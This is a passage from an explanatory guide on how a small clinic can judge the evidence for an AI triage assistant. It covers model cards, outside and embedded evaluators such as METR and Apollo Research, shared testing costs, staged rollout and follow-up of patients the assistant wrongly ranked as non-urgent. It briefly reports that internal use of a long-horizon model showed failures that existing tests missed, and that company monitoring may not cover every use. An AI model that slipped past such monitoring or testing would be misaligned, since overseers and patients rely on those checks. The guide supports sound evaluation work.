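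The clinic cannot get a miss rate from the card, because the developer did not test the model with the supplier's instructions or the clinic's patients and nurses. Cards are also hard to compare. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's card for that model leaves out many things that Anthropic's cards include. If a card leaves out a result, a buyer should not assume the result was good.

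Outside evaluators can make the evidence about a model more credible. When the nonprofit METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, OpenAI gave it access to the final model and its raw reasoning. METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. The clinic should want a similar disclosure from whoever tested the triage assistant.

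Since October 2026, some evaluators have worked inside AI developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research.

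Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

These evaluators can help the clinic indirectly. If they find that a developer has broken a safety commitment or overlooked a weakness, the clinic has a reason to look harder at any product built on that developer's models. But they mostly study other risks. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. Even if that argument is sound, an assistant built on one of the models could still miss strokes.

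The arrangement is also very new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report. Until those standards exist, a buyer can't infer much if embedded evaluators report no problems.

### Small buyers, unwilling suppliers and the cost of testing

A small clinic may have nobody who can calculate a sample size, and a large supplier may ignore the clinic's questions. The testing could also cost more than the clinic hopes to save. If a doctor who costs £100 an hour needs five minutes to decide the right answer for each past case, preparing 1,260 emergency cases takes 105 hours and costs £10,500.

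Clinics can share that cost. If 20 of them each contribute 63 emergencies, the cost falls to £525 per clinic. They can also hire a statistician together, and a supplier will find it harder to ignore 20 customers than one. If the clinics keep the prepared cases secret from the supplier, they can reuse them when it releases an update.

But a pooled result is an average, so it can hide a poor result at one clinic. Suppose the assistant misses 3% of emergencies at one clinic, six times the limit, and none at the others. It would miss about two of that clinic's 63 test cases, and the pool could still pass. Each clinic should therefore check its own results and, if it can, add more of its own cases. The clinics also rely on the same test, so any gaps in it affect all of them. AIUC warns that reliance on a few testers or methods can create "correlated false confidence".

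A sector profile for triage would help a clinic that lacks expertise, because the clinic would only have to follow the profile's instructions on test cases and limits. The profile would still be based on assumptions about a typical clinic, such as how soon a nurse reads each message.

A supplier may reasonably refuse to share its source code, which the clinic doesn't need for its test. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require suppliers to provide a ready-made test environment, so that others can repeat the tests with little effort. Stating the version, the number of test cases and the number of misses gives away very little to competitors, so if a supplier refuses to do so, the clinic should look elsewhere if it can. If every supplier refuses, the clinic has to weigh the risk of using an assistant it knows little about against the emergencies its staff miss now.

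Staged rollout lets a clinic gather evidence before it relies on the assistant. Bisconti and Galisai recommend it where nobody knows the right limit in advance. The clinic could start by running the assistant silently for three months while staff work as usual. This would cover about 500 emergencies without exposing any patient to the assistant's mistakes. The clinic could then use the assistant for 10% of cases for two months, and for all cases only if the results were good.

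OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from what it had learned.

A small stage limits the harm but gives the clinic less evidence. If the assistant misses 5% of emergencies, it would miss about 17 in two months at full scale, but fewer than two if it handled only 10% of cases. The smaller stage would include only about 33 emergencies, however, and there is an 18% chance that the assistant would catch them all, which could lead the clinic to expand the use of a dangerous product.

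The clinic also has to find urgent patients whom the assistant wrongly ranked as non-urgent. Such a patient may go to a hospital across town, and the clinic may never hear about it. Someone has to follow up a sample of the patients it ranked as non-urgent, or check hospital records for those who needed emergency care within two days. The clinic should also decide in advance how many of these errors will end the trial, because stopping will be harder after it has trained the staff and paid for the first year.
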